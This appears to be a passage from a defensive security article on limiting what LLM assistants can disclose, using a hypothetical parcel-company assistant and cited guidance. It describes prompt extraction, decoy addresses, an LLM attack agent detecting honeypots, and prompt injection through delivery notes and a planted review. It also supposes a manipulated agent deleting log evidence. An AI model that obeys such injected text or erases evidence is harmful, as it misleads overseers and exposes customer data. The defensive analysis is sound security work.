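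False text may also interfere with extraction itself. Li and colleagues found that extraction declined as prompts became more complex, and it declined further at their fourth level, which added dummy prompts and reminders to protect the instructions. But the fourth-level prompts were also longer, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the dummy text. They also didn't measure whether anyone acted on the dummy text.

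### Attack agents among honeypots

Decoys are useful only if attackers fall for them, and language models might be good at spotting fakes. In September 2026, Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues tested an attack agent on 12 genuinely vulnerable machines and 8 honeypots (*LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots*). The agent used OpenAI's o3-mini, a model from January 2025, and ran on a limited budget.

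The researchers gave the agent two tools for detecting honeypots. The first sent unusual network messages to a machine before any break-in and compared the replies with those of known honeypots and real machines. It recognised 4 of the 8 honeypots and didn't reject any real machines. The second, used after the agent had broken in, checked whether commands behaved as they would on a real machine and whether the machine could send data out to a collection server. It correctly identified all 16 machines it examined, 8 honeypots and 8 real ones.

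That perfect result depended heavily on the set-up, because Xie and colleagues had configured the real machines to allow the outgoing connection and the honeypots to block it. If a company also blocked outgoing connections from its real servers, the agent would have much less evidence for telling them apart from honeypots.

The second tool reduced the average amount the agent wasted on each honeypot it entered from 50 cents to about 4 cents. With a total budget of 5 dollars, the agent broke into 3.7 genuine machines on average, compared with 2.3 when it chose targets at random. It could break into only four of the genuine machines, so this was close to its maximum. With a budget of 1 dollar, the method did not change the number of break-ins. Each average comes from only three runs.

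For a defender, whether the agent touched a honeypot matters more than how much it spent, and it touched many. At 5 dollars, its reported entry rate was 58%, the same as random choice. It had also sent test messages to the honeypots it rejected in advance. On a monitored network, those messages could have raised an alarm, but in this experiment the attacker faced no penalty for being noticed.

This is encouraging for decoy addresses in prompts, because the decoy has to be believable only until the attacker's first request. Before then, the attacker has only a line of text to judge, without any of the evidence that the agent's tools relied on. The attacker could ask the assistant about the address again, or notice that no normal answer depends on it, but either would reveal less than probing a machine.

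The comparison is limited because the experiment used purpose-built tools to detect decoy machines, mostly well-known honeypot programs with recognisable quirks. It doesn't show how well a language model can recognise a false address by reading it, and newer models may be considerably better at that than o3-mini. A direct test would place real and false addresses in the same system prompt, let attack agents extract them, and record which address each agent tried first.

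## Reducing the architecture that can be disclosed

Filters and decoys deal with technical details that are already in the model's input. A company can also give the model only the details its task requires, which makes an attacker less likely to learn a table name, for example. It can then build the connected infrastructure so that an outsider who knows all of those details still gains no access.

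OWASP's advice has moved in the same direction. In August 2026 it replaced its entry on system prompt leakage with a broader one called "Hidden Context Exposure", according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*. The new entry can cover tool schemas, user roles, permission models and retrieved policies, among other things, according to Meiri's *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026* (2026). Developers should assume that outsiders can discover all of this, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, produced in partnership with OWASP.

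### Redesigning the parcel assistant

Suppose the parcel company has never reviewed its support assistant, and the model's input has filled up with details developers found convenient. To find out whether a detail is necessary, a developer can remove it from a test copy and check whether the assistant still answers typical questions correctly.

The system prompt contains the tariff service's internal address, the waiting time before a retry and the 50-euro limit on refunds. The address and the waiting time can move to the program code, which makes the connection anyway. The refund limit can move there too if the model passes each claim to a refund function, whose code approves it, rejects it or sends it to an employee. The model then reports the result, so it doesn't need the limit in its prompt to avoid promising money that the customer won't get. A customer could still discover the limit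 by claiming different amounts, but could no longer persuade the assistant to exceed it.

The tool schemas describe the shipment lookup as reading the `shipments` table in PostgreSQL, and the tariff tool takes the service's address as an input. The model needs only to be told that one tool finds a parcel by its tracking number and the other calculates the price of redirecting it. A neutral name such as `get_redirect_price` discloses nothing that isn't already on the company's website. A meaningless name such as `tool_7` would disclose even less, but the model would probably choose the wrong tool more often because it relies on names and descriptions.

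*Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM*, a guide from the security training company SecureFlag, also advises keeping authorisation requirements and role hints out of tool descriptions. If a description includes the rule that only depot managers can waive the redirection fee, an attacker who reads it learns whom to impersonate. The code has to check the user's role anyway, so the model doesn't need the rule.

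Tool results are easy to overlook. Programs often pass the model a database row with its column names attached, so the first lookup can disclose names that the developer has just removed from the schema. The parcel company's code should select the status, location and expected delivery date, give them ordinary labels and leave out the staff note.

How much of an error the model should see depends on who can fix it. If a tracking number is missing a digit, the code should tell the model, so that it can ask the customer for the full number. If the database reports a missing column, the code should write the complete message to an internal log and give the model only a generic error message and a reference number. The customer can give the reference number to staff, who use it to find the original message.

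The staff manuals should go into a separate index that the customer assistant can't search. A permission filter on a shared index would be simpler to add, but SC Media reports that when several customers share such a system, attackers may be able to infer the contents of other customers' documents even with authentication in place.

| Item | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tariff service | Address in the prompt and as a tool input | Address in program code; the model supplies only the parcel and destination |
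| Refund limit | A rule in the prompt | A check in the refund function |
| Shipment lookup | Description names PostgreSQL and `shipments` | "Finds a parcel by tracking number" |
| Lookup result | Whole row, including the staff note | Status, location and expected date |
| System errors | Full text from the database | General message and reference number |
| Documents | Help pages and staff manuals in one index | Help pages and customer guidelines only |
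| Credentials | Connection string within reach of the chart tool | Separate storage that only the lookup's code can read |
| Permission to see a parcel | An instruction to the model | A check in the code and the database |

The statistics assistant for shops needs a bigger change, because its model writes SQL and receives most of the database schema. The company could replace free-form queries with a few fixed functions, such as late deliveries by month, late deliveries by depot and average delivery time by country. The model would choose a function and fill in the dates, and ordinary code would contain the SQL. The model would no longer write queries, so an attacker couldn't reconstruct the schema from displayed ones.

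An engineering blog post, tianpan.co's *Tool Schema Design Is Your Blast Radius* (2026), recommends the same approach for other tools, for example a function that fetches pages only from approved sites. The model can't call a function that the application never registered, so this protection doesn't depend on the model following an instruction.

If shops need to ask free-form questions, the company can use database views, which are saved queries that look like tables. The model would see a view called `deliveries` with five plainly named columns and could write SQL for it. It would never receive the names of the underlying tables, and its database account would not have permission to read those tables.

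A shorter input also reveals less to anyone who copies it on the way to the model, and an output filter can't prevent that copying. But a shorter input doesn't remove anything the model learned in training, so the company should also delete internal host names from old support tickets before fine-tuning a model on them.

### Checking each connection as if everything were public

The company should then assume that attackers know everything still in the model's input and the code behind it. For each connection, it should ask what an attacker with that knowledge could do.

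| Connection | Control | Attack that fails even after full disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Shipment lookup | Parameterised queries | SQL injection through the tracking number |
| Customer records | Row-level permissions under the user's own identity | Reading another customer's parcel data |
| Tariff service | Fixed address, restricted outgoing requests and a login | SSRF to other internal services |
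| Metadata service | No route from the tools, and few rights for the machine's account | Theft of useful cloud credentials |
| Chart tool | Isolated environment with no credentials or network access | Reading keys or the connection string |

With a parameterised query, the program sends the database a fixed command with a placeholder and supplies the tracking number separately. The NCSC explains that the database then cannot interpret the input as an instruction, whatever it contains.

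However, a placeholder can stand for a value but not for the name of a table or column. CodeWall's agent got into McKinsey's Lilli through field names that Lilli's code copied into the command. If the parcel company lets shops choose how to sort their statistics, its code should check the choice against a fixed list of columns.

Parameterised queries don't help when the model writes the whole command. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian note that attackers can use prompt injection to bypass a system prompt that forbids dangerous operations such as deleting data. An assistant that writes SQL therefore needs a database account that can only read approved views.

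Row-level permissions limit which records a user can reach. In PostgreSQL, a rule on a table can restrict each query to the current user's rows. The application has to take the user's identity from the login session, because an attacker could prompt the model to fill in another customer's number. Trend Micro's Pandora lacked this kind of control.

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a public case that closely resembles the parcel assistant. A shop's chatbot looked up any order number without checking whether the order belonged to the person asking. Order numbers were the letters ABC and six digits, so there were at most a million, and the shop didn't limit how many someone could try. The chatbot gave out other customers' email addresses and shipping details. A shorter schema would not have helped, because the attacker didn't need a table name, but an ownership check would have stopped the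 attack.

Many parcel customers don't log in, which makes it harder to check that a parcel is theirs. The company could show anyone with a tracking number only the delivery status, ask for the postcode before showing more, and block repeated wrong guesses. It could also require customers to log in before they redirect a parcel.

The check also has to run on every call. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly with agencies from the US, the UK, Canada and New Zealand, gives the example of a support agent that keeps relying on permissions granted when it started. An attacker who compromises a scheduling component can then use the agent's account-management functions and move on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

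Row-level permissions don't stop an attack that misuses the victim's own rights. If a sender hides instructions in the delivery notes, the assistant may follow them while serving the recipient, and redirect the parcel using the recipient's permission. The NCSC endorses the rule, taken from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. Once the assistant has read the sender's notes, it should be able to do only what the sender could. The redirection tool could enforce this by requiring the recipient to confirm the new address on a separate page.

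To prevent SSRF, the tariff tool's code should build the address itself, and the network should allow the application to contact only the few services it uses. The network rule still protects the company if a developer later adds a tool that accepts any address. The tariff service should also require a login, which TicketOracle's administrative service did not require.

The metadata service needs a different control for each kind of tool. AWS's newer version protects against many forged requests, but a program running in the chart tool can open the required session like any other software on the machine. The company therefore has to block the chart tool's network access to the service. It should also give the machine's account as few rights as possible, so that a stolen token gives an attacker little access.

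The chart tool only needs to take in delivery times and return a picture. The company can run it in a container with no network access, no shared folders and no connection string in its environment variables, and delete the container after each request. A program in that container could still report the operating system and software versions, but those details would matter only if the attacker also had a way to break out of the container.

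A company can test all this by giving a security tester the full system prompt, tool schemas and source code. If the tester gets in, the company has a flaw to repair, even if an outsider might have taken months to find it. The test also avoids confabulated answers, because the tester works from the real configuration.

### The costs of disclosing less

Hiding parts of a database schema from a model can make its queries less accurate. Suppose the statistics assistant can no longer see the column with the promised delivery date. If a shop asks how many parcels were late, the model may invent a column, and the query fails. Or it may compare the delivery date with the shipping date and count every parcel that took more than three days. The second error is worse because the shop gets a believable but wrong number. The company could supply only the parts of the schema that each question requires,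 but an attacker could collect the rest by asking more questions.

Fixed functions avoid this kind of mistake but limit what people can ask. A shop that wants to know whether late parcels lead to more returns will get no answer if nobody has written a function for it. The company can record such requests and add functions for the common ones, although each new function takes work and needs its own security review. Adding a function that runs any query would remove the limit but bring back the original problem.

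A company that runs a support assistant open to the public should ask how little access the assistant needs. Unit 42's *Navigating Security Tradeoffs of AI Agents* instead frames the question as how few controls companies can apply to agents without seriously undermining the return on their investment, which seems the wrong way round for this kind of assistant.

General error messages slow down repairs. A developer who sees "column does not exist" can often fix the fault in minutes, but a customer with only a reference number has to contact someone who can search the log. The model also loses information it might have used to correct its request. The company can limit these problems by keeping detailed error messages in its test system and replacing them only in the public one.

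Customers also have legitimate questions about an assistant, such as whether it can read their past complaints, whether staff can see the conversation, and whether another company processes their messages. Answering them does not require disclosing a table name or an internal address. The parcel company could publish a page that lists the kinds of data the assistant can read and the actions it can take, and have the assistant answer questions about its capabilities from that page. These answers would be more reliable than a model's description of itself. Attackers would learn the same facts, which is acceptable if the connections passed the check.

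### Responding to a disclosure

If someone reports that the assistant has disclosed a technical detail, the company should first compare the answer with the real configuration. The database needs no repair if the assistant made up a table name, but if the name is real, the model received information it may not need.

If the answer contained a credential, the company should revoke it immediately, before finding out how it leaked. Issuing a new credential isn't enough if the old one still works. Attackers can use a stolen credential within seconds, so the company also has to check what the old one was used for.

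For a technical detail, the next step is to search the logs for signs that someone used it. The search for `shipments` should focus on places where the name shouldn't appear, such as customers' messages, tool inputs and requests the database rejected. Searching everything would return every ordinary lookup, because the company's own queries contain the name. The NCSC recommends watching for failed tool calls because an attacker will probably have to refine an attack before it works. The search should cover logs from well before the reported conversation, since other people may have received the same answer earlier.

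This is possible only if the company has kept suitable records. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre recommends logging who asked, which sources the application accessed and what it returned. It also warns that the logs can become a new source of leaks. A log of complete model inputs contains every system prompt and customer record the model received, so fewer employees should have access to it than to the assistant's settings. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners add that agents shouldn't be able to write to the logs, which would stop a manipulated agent from deleting evidence.

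The company should then fix the weakness before renaming anything. If the shipment lookup is open to SQL injection, renaming the table to `parcels_2` leaves the flaw in place, and an attacker can learn the new name the same way as the old one. Renaming a table also means changing every program that uses it, which can take longer than repairing the query. The company can switch off the affected tool until the repair is ready. Once it has repaired the query and removed the table's name from the model's input, it usually has no reason to rename the table.

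If the logs show that somebody reached customer data, the company has an ordinary data breach. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises treating it as one by containing the incident, establishing its scope and notifying people where appropriate.

### What the official guidance rests on

OWASP and the national agencies agree that code outside the model should control access. The support for their advice ranges from tests to professional judgement.

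For its 2026 list, OWASP (2026) compared its experts' ranking with thousands of real incidents. The comparison is better evidence for the order of the risks than for the remedies, because a count of incidents doesn't show which control would have prevented them. The order also depends partly on judgement. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection is first on the list but wouldn't be in the top ten if OWASP had ranked risks by incidents alone. OWASP attributes this to companies working hard to prevent injection, so that fewer successful attacks become public. That may be true, but the incident count would also be low if experts had overestimated the risk.

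Hidden context exposure ranks eighth on the list, one place lower than system prompt leakage did in 2025. Meiri, whose employer Akamai is about to offer a detector for this kind of probing, nevertheless writes that it has gained prominence. SecureFlag's severity rating is more useful to the parcel company than this ranking. It ranges from informational to critical, depending on whether the hidden text contains secrets and whether the application relies on it for access control.

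The NCSC bases its advice on how databases and language models process text. For parameterised queries, this reasoning is at least as convincing as an experiment, because the design of the database rules out SQL injection. The NCSC's view that prompt injection may never have an equivalent fix is a cautiously worded prediction.

The joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, which illustrates its recommendations with invented scenarios, is the strictest. It advises organisations to use AI agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data. The parcel assistant handles home addresses and refunds, so a strict reading would rule out much of what it does. Where to draw the line is a judgement about acceptable risk that experiments can't settle.

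The advice differs most on instructions to the model. The joint guidance recommends explicit rules about what an agent must not do, along with limits the agent can't override. OWASP advises against using system prompts to control behavior where possible, and Unit 42 tells companies not to rely on security instructions in system prompts at all. The TicketOracle tests support treating such instructions as an extra layer of protection at most, since one model obeyed instructions in a planted review despite a stricter prompt.

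Some advice from model developers and cloud providers responds to specific attacks. For example, Google recommended minimal permissions after the Vertex AI case. AWS based its claim about its newer metadata service on real flaws, but it was assessing its own product. Microsoft's decision not to treat prompt extraction as a vulnerability is consistent with OWASP's position, but Microsoft offers no test results to support it.

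Trimming tool schemas and hiding database names is sensible engineering, but this advice has the least direct support. Researchers haven't measured how many intrusions it would prevent. A company with limited time should start with credentials, permission checks and network restrictions, and remove unnecessary details whenever it edits the prompt.
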